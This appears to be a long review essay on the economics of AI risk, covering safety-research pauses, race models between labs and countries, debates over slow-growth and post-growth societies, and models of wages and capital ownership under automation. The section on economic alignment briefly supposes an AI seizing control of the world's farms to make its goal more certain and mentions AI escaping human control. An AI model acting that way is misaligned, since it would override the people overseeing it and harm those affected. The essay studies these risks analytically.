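A regulator in this model wants to guarantee that the hazard will never exceed about 5 per cent a month and that development will finish no more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. Without safety research, the state risk of the final AI alone would be 57 times that hazard ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes almost six halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the reduction takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent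 as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both guarantees.

One policy that can work is to put all computing power into safety for a year and then develop AI along the original path. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the original path then takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest stays on safety. This policy cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value those services would have provided over five years.

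The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. At the start of the 18 months, waiting adds very little state risk, and much of the danger still lies ahead, where new knowledge could reduce it. Near the end, the current AI is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than safety research removes. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause begun after about month 16 makes catastrophe more likely.

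Gan and Trammell agree that time spent with dangerous technology is risky. Their advice differs because safety knowledge in Gan's model accumulates month by month, much like the fixed schedule in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of fatal growth. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the danger in Gan's model too. So the case for delay depends mostly on how much a month of safety research achieves, which no one knows.

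A rich society might find it easier to give up that 13 per cent. Gan's calculation can't show this, because it leaves out how rich the customers already are. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives every unit of AI services the same weight, but notes that growth makes safety relatively more valuable if richer people care less about extra consumption.

### Several builders instead of one

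All these planners decide for everybody, but companies and countries build AI in competition with one another. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman designed an early model of such a race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees disaster, and 1, which rules it out. Cutting safety makes a team faster, and the fastest team wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e) × s, where e stands for enmity. Teams have no reason to cut safety when e is 0, because they don't mind who wins. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and closely matched teams push one another to lower their safety.

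In this model, the teams' wealth does not affect how safe the race is, but how the losers fare does. Abundance might therefore make a race safer if the winner had to share it. One way to require sharing is a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. The promise would have to be credible, since a team that expects the winner to break it will race just as hard.

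*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a binding common rule that served their joint interests, it would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Each company races because it bears only part of the danger its speed adds and because arriving first wins customers. Competition for customers matters more, partly because Gan set its strength to account for whatever the other motives could not explain in the companies' choice to put half their computing power into research.

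In this model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Safety requirements without a speed limit are also weak. Forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but not to a speed limit.

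Racing isn't inevitable in every model. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, and each can see what the other has done. Safety advances at a steady pace, and the firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. The result depends on how large the hazard is:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace and racing is the stable outcome.
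- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range both firms would usually be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

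In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms maximize profit and value an extra dollar just as much when they are richer. Wealth could still help indirectly, because firms that discount the future less are more likely to pace. But the investors who now supply much of the money for AI may want quick returns.

Even a very large danger may not deter a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the harm from a catastrophe does not affect either side's decision. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster whoever builds it, a country that holds back while its rival builds it still runs that risk but gives up its chance of winning the prize. A rich country has more to lose in a disaster, but holding back would not make it safer, so the caution in Jones's models disappears. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this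 result because the firms in their model can respond to each other, so a pause by one can lead the other to pause.

Hardly any work examines whether competitors slow down as they grow rich. The most direct attempt is a student's draft thesis with some errors, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), which combines Jones's first model with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race. In this model, two teams stop racing once they are rich enough that winning a larger share of consumption no longer justifies the risk, but they stop very late. In one example with log utility, a planner would stop at a one-in-three chance of extinction, while the race continues until the chance is about three in four.

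Currie assumes that the benefit of AI is consumption, which matters less and less to people who already have plenty. Governments may want AI for security instead. In the arms-race model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of their rivalry. A country that pauses alone always loses ground, so both countries keep safety to the minimum. A lead over a rival is a positional good, so growth cannot give it to both countries at once.

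## Arguments over whether a slower, richer or post-growth society would build AI more safely

In the economic models, faster growth can make a society safer if it speeds up protection along with danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that growth does this for AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he asked whether a world growing at 1 per cent a year had a better chance of friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI that reliably shares human goals, than one growing at 4 per cent. He pictured the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

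### Yudkowsky's case for slow growth

Yudkowsky had grown up thinking of economic growth as plainly good, and he still thought it would be if technology kept advancing steadily. His worry about AI has three steps:

1. Friendly AI needs deep theory, above all a way for an AI to improve itself without changing its goals. Each insight builds on earlier ones, so ten times as many researchers can't finish in a tenth of the time.
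2. Engineers can assemble unfriendly AI from many pieces that different teams develop at once, and it probably gains more from sheer computing power.
3. Growth brings more researchers and computers to both kinds of work, so it speeds up unfriendly AI more.

He would rather have had until 2055 than until 2035. He expected the objection that a richer world has more money for safety research, and replied that it also has more money for AI research in general. He didn't recommend trying to slow the economy down, because the effect would be tiny and many of the methods are dangerous. He asked instead whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up growth.

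In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on its first two steps. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives after about 35.

Either way, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then. Slow growth helps in this example only by leaving more years for something else to happen, such as a surge of interest in safety. Yudkowsky thought a surge was likely because the movement of people worried about AI was growing faster than the economy. If safety work grew by 15 per cent a year whatever the economy did, it would take about 41 years, soon enough in the stagnant world but a few years too late in the growing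 one. If economic growth raised that rate to 20 per cent, safety work would take about 33 years and finish in time in the growing world too. Another commenter pointed out that the argument depends on how strongly the economy affects the movement's growth, and said he didn't know how to measure that.

### Is the chain of reasoning too long?

Paul Christiano, who later ran a team working on alignment at OpenAI, thought the whole argument very unlikely to matter. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he broke it into five claims:

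- The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly.
- AI will arrive quite soon.
- A theory of stable goals decides which kind people get.
- The main difficulty with that theory is that its insights must come in sequence.
- A slightly larger economy this year noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel.

Christiano gave none of these five claims more than even odds, and he put the chance that all were true at under 1 per cent. He guessed that even if they were all true, a year of 1 per cent higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002 per cent worse. The expected harm is therefore less than about 0.00002 per cent. He expected growth to do far more good than that just by reducing the risk of war.

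Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes, as a sceptic could have done with the moon landing. He called the claim about timing irrelevant, merged the third and fourth claims, and gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour of those that remained. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly 50 to 66 per cent. He cared more about the direction of the effect than its size, since even a small harm counts against growth unless growth has some larger benefit.

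Yudkowsky was right that multiplying separate guesses is misleading when the claims tend to be true together, but this doesn't make his own account of AI any more likely. Christiano pointed out that growth could affect the future in many other ways, and asked whether the main effect of economic progress in 1600 had been on AI research. Indirect effects, such as better education and government, matter more the further away AI is. AI is closer now than it was in 2013, which weakens Christiano's reply. It also weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because an extra percentage point of growth has less time to add up.

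Christiano argued in favor of growth that it speeds up what people are trying to do more than it speeds up things nobody wants, such as accidents, wars and natural disasters. If people are mostly trying to do good things, the balance should improve. This reasoning fits an AI race badly, because the people in it take each step deliberately even though none of them intends the catastrophe.

Katja Grace, who later founded AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's premises about research but argued that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, each starting out ignorant. In her view, growth is therefore more like slowing time down than speeding it up. A driverless car, for example, gives its owner an extra hour to think.

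Grace's argument works if growth makes researchers more productive without adding to their number. In practice, AI companies have hired many more people and bought far more computers. Her argument also does not rebut the premise that unfriendly AI gains more from computing power than friendly AI does, which is easier to defend now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

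One of the most popular comments on the post made a more basic objection, that research is such a small part of world output that almost anything could outweigh the effect of general growth on it. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow both economies while speeding up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was that small a part. Recent spending supports the commenter's argument, since the biggest American technology companies have been raising their capital spending many times faster than any large economy grows. A country whose economy stopped growing could still build advanced AI quickly if it put its money into doing so.

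### What stagnation might do to politics

Growth could also affect AI by changing how people behave. One commenter expected a slowdown in a democracy to make people more willing to take technological risks to restore growth, and less willing to listen to or fund cautious dissenters. Another wanted people to build AI in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and worried that slow growth would make everyone bitter and cut-throat.

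The first comment is about how fast an economy grows, and the second is mostly about how rich and trusting a society is. A country can stay rich, peaceful and orderly while growing slowly, as Japan has since the early 1990s. Survey evidence gives the commenters a little support. People who grew up during faster growth do think in less zero-sum terms, but the difference is very small, and Benjamin Friedman's histories of tolerance in good times include several exceptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters in a slump accept more danger from new technology.

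A third commenter suggested that socialist policies might help by weakening the incentive to invent for profit and making it easier to fund research that earns nothing. Later writers have developed this idea much further.

### Pueyo's thought experiment

Post-growth views hold that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher GDP. Advocates of degrowth, the more radical branch, want those countries to produce and consume less. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) applied degrowth to AI in a thought experiment. He supposed that engineers had solved the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems pursued their intended goals, and that governments left markets almost entirely alone.

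Competition then causes the disaster. The firms that grow fastest come to dominate, and firms grow mainly out of the money they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − dividends and interest paid to households − depreciation − taxes

A firm gains by cutting everything it pays out. Wages fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. AI systems replace senior managers as well as clerks. Firms that pay their human owners lose out to firms that have none, so dividends disappear too. By then hardly anyone can buy anything and firms sell only to one another, so the economy may keep growing but no longer benefits people.

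Nick Bostrom suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large output would make everyone rich. Pueyo answers that growth might come mostly from things like online services, while land and energy still limited the food supply. If firms wanted that land and energy for other purposes, food could become too expensive for anyone with a small share. He also compares people living off the profits of automated firms to parasites. Most parasites die young and survive as species by breeding fast, and he sees no way for shareholders to do the same.

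He finds some hope in how thorough the disaster is. Rich people can protect themselves from pollution and poverty, but not from this, so they have a selfish reason to support a different economy.

The thought experiment is useful because it shows that harm could follow even if every AI did exactly what it was told. But much of the result comes from the assumptions. Today's shareholders can dismiss managers who refuse to pay them, and courts will enforce their right to do so. Firms without owners could win only if governments stopped enforcing such rights or owners gave them up. Pueyo argues that advertising and automated decisions might gradually bring this about, but he has no evidence of how strong the pressure is.

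Pueyo wants an economy that rewards altruism and sufficiency. Firms would publish an audited "common good balance sheet" of their effects on society, which could include a score for how dangerous their software is, and governments and customers would favour firms with good results. With less pressure to innovate, technology might also advance more slowly. But if firms that look after people lose to firms that don't, a degrowth country might lose to a growing one in the same way. Pueyo says that countries would first have to bring global markets under democratic control, but he doesn't explain why the countries that are winning would agree to this.

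### Economic alignment

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make a broader claim. They argue that people can hardly expect AI to share human values if they build it in an economy that doesn't, and that the risks would probably be much lower in a post-growth economy. They give five reasons:

- The economy would aim at human wellbeing and a healthy environment.
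- People would develop and use AI for social and environmental benefit.
- The goal would be to have enough, instead of growing exponentially.
- Companies would be less caught up in a race for profit.
- Strong policies would limit inequality and share the benefits.

The first two reasons mostly describe what a post-growth economy is. Sharing the benefits would be good in itself, but it wouldn't stop an AI from escaping human control. The case for lower existential risk therefore depends on aiming to have enough and on ending the race.

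O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximizing with satisficing, which means meeting several needs adequately without pursuing any one goal to the extreme. They use the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth, as a guide. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need, and its outer ring marks the most the planet can sustain. They think an AI told to get everyone between the two rings would be less likely to cause a disaster than one told to maximize GDP.

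That comparison is plausible, but nobody proposes to build an AI that maximizes GDP. The claim that building advanced AI in a growing economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal" comes with no explanation of how this would happen. Developers train their models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks. A flaw in that training could give a model the wrong goals whether a corporation or a cooperative owned it.

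Modest goals can be dangerous too. An AI told to ensure nobody goes hungry might seize control of the world's farms to make success slightly more certain. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing means more than stopping at a minimum, but engineers would still have to get an AI to adopt such a goal. Pueyo assumed they had already solved that technical problem.

The argument about the race is better. In some of the economic models, companies race mainly because they compete for customers, so removing the profit motive could slow them down. O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profits with collective ownership. This is hard for one company to do alone. OpenAI began as a not-for-profit in 2015 but set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more money for computing. A national rule covering every laboratory would avoid that pressure within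 the country.

To cover every country, they propose an international institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's discoveries don't give any member a military lead over the others, so the members have little reason to cheat. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

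Their most concrete proposal is to slow development directly by capping resources, for instance by limiting the energy data centres use or giving developers a fixed amount of computing power. By their figures, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every five months from 2010 to 2024, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware doubled about every 23 months. If the energy for training stayed fixed and efficiency kept improving at that rate, computing power would grow about fortyfold in ten years, instead of several-million-fold. The gain in safety would be smaller than this suggests, because developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. They estimate that the smallest model able to pass one standard test halved in size about every three months between 2022 and 2024, although they had only five data points.

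A government could cap data centres while still pursuing growth everywhere else. It could also follow the advice of O'Neill and colleagues to prefer AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own. Neither measure requires a post-growth economy, which helps anyone who wants them soon. They cite a forecast that put the first general AI system in 2032, and no rich country looks likely to have given up on growth by then.

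### Would an economy without growth be zero-sum?

In *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) argues that Western countries have been drifting towards zero growth since the 1970s, and that stopping growth would make people fight over what there is. If the economy stays the same size, one group can get more only if another gets less. Firms then try to keep competitors out instead of making new things, and countries start trade wars. As a symptom, he points to the fall in Americans' trust in their government, from 77 per cent in 1964 to 17 per cent in 2019.

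The arithmetic is right for total income, but it doesn't follow that people must fight. Post-growth writers propose income caps, public services and shorter working weeks partly to prevent this. But such policies require rich people to give something up whenever poor people gain, and they are easier to pass when everyone's income is rising. Naudé cites advocates of low growth who acknowledge that inequality tends to rise without growth.

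His evidence from the West is less convincing. Western growth has slowed but not stopped, and American output is more than three times what it was in 1980. Trust could have fallen because of wars, scandals or widening inequality. A half-century of slow growth may be a poor guide to a society that chose to stop growing and planned for it.

Some of what Naudé dislikes about stagnation might help with AI safety. He complains that society has become risk-averse and hostile to radical innovation, and people who fear a reckless AI race would welcome both attitudes. But these attitudes provide little protection. The AI boom was already under way in May 2023, when his paper described an economy that had lost its ability to innovate.

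A zero-sum economy would be most dangerous in relations between countries. A government that can't raise living standards at home may look for success abroad, and military AI would be an obvious way to pursue it. Post-growth writers might answer that growing countries have fought many wars over the resources they needed to keep growing. Too few rich countries have stopped growing to settle the question.

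### Rivalry that outlasts wealth

States and companies also build dangerous technology because they fear one another, and being rich doesn't remove that fear. This objection applies to the arguments for slow growth, fast growth and post-growth alike.

Carl Shulman, one of the designers of the AI race model, made this objection in 2020 in a comment on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, Ben Snodin's review of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. Many readers will have seen it in the forum discussion of the draft itself, where a commenter called Buck quoted it that November.

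Shulman disputed the assumption that humanity decides together how much risk to accept in return for consumption. If it did, he argued, a single planner for the whole world would have no enemies and so no reason to build nuclear weapons. The planner would also have prepared properly for a new coronavirus after the SARS outbreak. Real governments behave differently because each country gets only part of the benefit of making the world safer, and because politicians think about their own terms of office. Fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are".

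One reply in that discussion was that impatience matters more than rivalry. If Americans cared about everyone in the world as much as about themselves, they might pay ten times as much for safety, but if they cared fully about future generations, thousands of times as much. Shulman answered that caring about the future also makes winning more attractive. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union because they feared totalitarianism would last for ever.

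He added that cooperation among people alive today would be enough to get almost all the safety available. Shulman's later paper with the philosopher Elliott Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. If that is right, rich countries already have the money and the motive, and a further rise in income may not change much.

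Nuclear weapons fit Shulman's view. The United States, one of the world's richest countries, has thousands of warheads, and North Korea, one of the poorest, built its own. But rivalries can end. France and Germany fought three wars in seventy years and now share a currency. Prosperity probably helped, though so did American protection and a common enemy.

Whether a rich and contented country would stop racing to build AI depends largely on what it needs to feel secure. For decades China kept no more than a few hundred warheads while the two superpowers had tens of thousands, apparently because it only needed to be able to strike back. Nobody knows whether AI works in a similar way. If it does, such a country could stop once it was able to defend itself. But if a small lead in AI would let one country disarm another, both would keep going because no amount would be enough.

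Companies face a milder version of the problem. A company that falls behind may lose customers and its best researchers, but it won't be invaded, and a government can make competing companies follow the same rules. This may be why Anthropic could delay a training run by six weeks in 2026 but could not have delayed it for years.

### Reaching safety first and deciding later

Some philosophers think humanity should make itself safe before deciding what kind of society to build. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. People would then take as long as they needed to work out what future they want before doing anything irreversible, a period he calls the long reflection. William MacAskill also supports the idea, though in *What We Owe the Future* he treats it more as an ideal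 to approach than as something likely to happen in full.

The long reflection would suit a society that could meet everyone's basic needs, since hungry people can't be expected to wait. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection, the society would also have to keep its risk of catastrophe to no more than about 0.01 per cent a year, a tenth of the present risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

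Slower growth would make little difference in the very long run. In Cato Unbound's *Slow Growth Is Plenty Fast* (2014), Robin Hanson calculates that a thousand doublings of the economy, which he considers plenty for a very advanced civilization, would take fifteen thousand years at the industrial rate of growth and a million years at the farming era's rate. Even a million years is short compared with the age of the universe. But people alive now would miss out on better medicine and might stay poor for longer.

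*Against Explosive Growth* goes further and predicts that people who had reflected properly wouldn't choose explosive growth this century, because they prefer gradual change to shocks. That may well be true of comfortable people, but someone with a fatal disease might prefer the shock. There would also be little need for reflection if its result were already known.

Hanson objects to the long reflection because of the power it would require. Most large changes in history came from many people making small choices, and nobody approved them as a whole. To prevent irreversible changes for centuries, some authority would have to stop people worldwide from trying new things, including having more children or settling new places. He fears that a government strong enough to do this would make bad decisions and never give up its power, which could bring about the kind of permanent mistake the reflection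 was supposed to prevent.

A narrower agreement would need less political power to enforce, but it would be easier to break. In 1972, countries agreed to ban biological weapons without setting up inspections, and the Soviet Union then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. The biggest AI data centres are much easier to find than a biological laboratory, because they cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could enforce a limit on AI without controlling everything else, as long as dangerous systems still needed data centres this large.

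## Economic models of output, wages and ownership when machines do the work

Even if people get through the dangerous period and build AI that does what they want, they might not live in abundance. The machines could excel at some kinds of work while other kinds remain scarce, or they could do everything and make only their owners rich. Economists have modelled both cases. Their models also help to answer whether a society without human labour could pay for itself, as a stable economic system must.

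### How one slow task holds back the rest

Take an economy that needs two kinds of work in equal measure, designing things and building them. Machines do the designing (M) and people do the building (H). If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, output is

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/M + ½ × 1/H)

With one unit each of machine work and human work, output is 1. Ten units of machine work raise it to 1.82 and a hundred units to 1.98. If human work stays the same, more machine work can never raise output above 2, because there are not enough people to build everything the machines design.

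The builders end up earning about four times as much as before. In a competitive market, each kind of work earns what one more unit of it would add to output, and one more builder now adds far more than one more design. The builders' share of output therefore rises from half to nearly all, while output itself almost doubles. The owners of the machines earn almost nothing.

Now suppose machines learn to build as well as people do. Machines and people can then share both tasks, and output becomes

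Y = (M + H) / 2

which has no ceiling.

| Machine work | Output if machines only design | People's total pay | Output if machines do both tasks | People's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 | Unlimited | 0.5 |

With ten units of machine work, letting machines do the building triples output and cuts people's pay by 70 per cent, back to where it started. Adding more machines then leaves pay unchanged, while its share of output shrinks towards zero.

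Economists call a task like building in this example a bottleneck or a weak link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled an economy with many such tasks, which machines gradually take over. Each takeover adds to the income of machine owners. But machine-made goods also get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as they have with food since farmers mechanized. Services that are hard to improve take up a growing share of the economy, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

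These two effects can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily, and workers can keep a substantial share of income even when machines do nearly everything. Aghion and colleagues chose that pace to show that the balance is possible, and had no firm view on the real pace.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to put numbers on this with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the answer is

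new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In the example of designing and building, s and σ are both one half, so output doubles. The formula gives these increases for two more realistic cases:

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

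Jones and Tonetti consider 0.3 the most realistic elasticity. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive work adds about as much to output as a good decade of ordinary growth. At 0.75, it more than triples output. The calculation assumes that physical work doesn't speed up, which is hard to believe because unlimited cognitive work would include designing robots.

Computers provide some evidence for a low elasticity of substitution. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen. But these figures mostly predate the boom in AI data centres, and they describe machines that could do only some of the work.

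Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, including research. More automation brings more ideas, which bring more automation, so growth speeds up. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises very slowly, reaching 2.5 per cent a year in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the existing trend. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth is close to 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

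In the very long run, growth and the division of income depend on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, all income goes to their owners and growth explodes. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, the owners' share falls towards zero and growth drops to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slower simulation, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one was coming.

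One part of the historical evidence behind the simulations is weak. Nobody keeps records of what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Critics think the model predicts growth that is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task alike, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them up. Coey adds that decades of old data can't reflect what AI developers have learned in the past few years. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent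 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which they seem to have revised upwards since March. Coey's point about research is a good one for tasks that are merely difficult, but it is weaker where the law or customers require a person to do the work.

Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links hold back the benefits of AI but may bring forward its risks, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

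### Wages when computers can do any job

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether people will keep an essential task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that they won't. In his model, computers with enough computing power can eventually do any work that people do, including physical work, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Economists and AI developers call AI with this ability artificial general intelligence (AGI).

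Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food and keeping order are likely examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps, he suggests, academic economics.

Machines end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, the amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and sooner or later it would pay to move some computing power across. People may keep some supplementary work for good, because doing it by machine never becomes worth the computing power. Leaving that work aside, output is eventually

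Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. This has the same form as the formula for machines that both design and build. Once Q is large, doubling it doubles output, even without any other invention.

A worker's wage is then A multiplied by the computing power needed to replace that worker. Suppose replacing a worker takes ten chips, and each chip adds $5,000 a year to output. The worker earns $50,000 a year, because hiring them frees ten chips for something else. Adding a million chips doesn't change the wage, since each chip still adds $5,000. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, or employers would already have switched to machines.

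Wages need not fall even if the labour share approaches zero. If output grew by 7 per cent a year and total wages stayed constant, a labour share of 60 per cent would fall to about 0.07 per cent in a century.

Restrepo's figures also suggest how far the economy is from this point. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. All the world's computers together perform about 10^21, on a 2023 estimate, which is equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The long-run limit might be 10^54, which would make all human brains combined a negligible share of the total. These numbers are a poor guide to timing, because software may do a job with far less computing power than a brain uses. Better software could also lower individual wages. If it cut the chips needed for the job above from ten to one, and nothing else improved, the wage would fall to $5,000.

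Workers as a group are safer, according to Restrepo. They could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, their work there must be worth at least as much, so total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. Particular groups can still lose badly. When limited computing power holds automation back, machines take over gradually and total wages rise along the way. When missing know-how holds it back, a breakthrough can suddenly wipe out the value of a scarce skill, as happened to the builders once machines could build.

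### Inputs that stay scarce

Restrepo's zone depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. In practice, workers would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to bid against the AGI economy for them.

Phone buyers were in this position in 2026. AI data centres took so many memory chips that phone and computer makers ran short, which was a large part of the reason phone prices rose and cheap phones became scarcer. A buyer whose wage had not changed could only afford a worse phone than before.

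The chip shortage will probably ease as companies build more memory factories, but nobody can create much more land. Restrepo replies that AGI would help people get more out of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. But a tenant could still lose more in rent than they gained in wages. Pueyo had a similar worry about small shareholders and the price of food.

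### Why ownership would matter more

If wages keep their value but fall as a share of income, nearly all the gains go to whoever owns the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider who those owners would be. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

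Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when the accumulation of capital corrected itself. In the case where machines could only design, a tenfold increase in their number cut their owners' total income from 0.5 to about 0.17 and more than tripled the builders' pay, so workers gained as the rich invested more. When machines can both design and build, the same increase raises the owners' income from 0.5 to 5 and leaves wages unchanged, so nothing stops those who save most from pulling further ahead.

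Small differences in returns compound over time. A fortune that grows by 10 per cent a year will, after a century, be about six times as large as one that started equal but grew by 8 per cent. Rich investors have an advantage because they can afford better advice and can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and many of the most promising AI companies have been private.

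People would also enter the automated economy with very unequal wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of the shares that American households own in public companies, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is property, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses aren't used in automated production. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because they have been catching up by giving their workers better equipment, and this would no longer help once equipment didn't need workers.

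Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax on capital that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. It would have to be global because owners can move their investments abroad just by building their next machines there. If they do, and capital earns 5 per cent a year, a low-tax country will have twice as much capital as a high-tax one that started level after about a decade, or after a year if capital earns 100 per cent.

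Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth, since growth in such an economy comes from saving. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption would avoid this problem, but that ownership would still become more concentrated. The gap between fortunes also depends on families saving for generations, which few have managed. They expect this to become easier with trusts and with AI systems that can bind themselves to a plan.

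### Objections to the forecast and the tax

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. This doesn't explain how people with no income would get what the robots make, since they couldn't buy it and the owners have no obvious reason to give it away.

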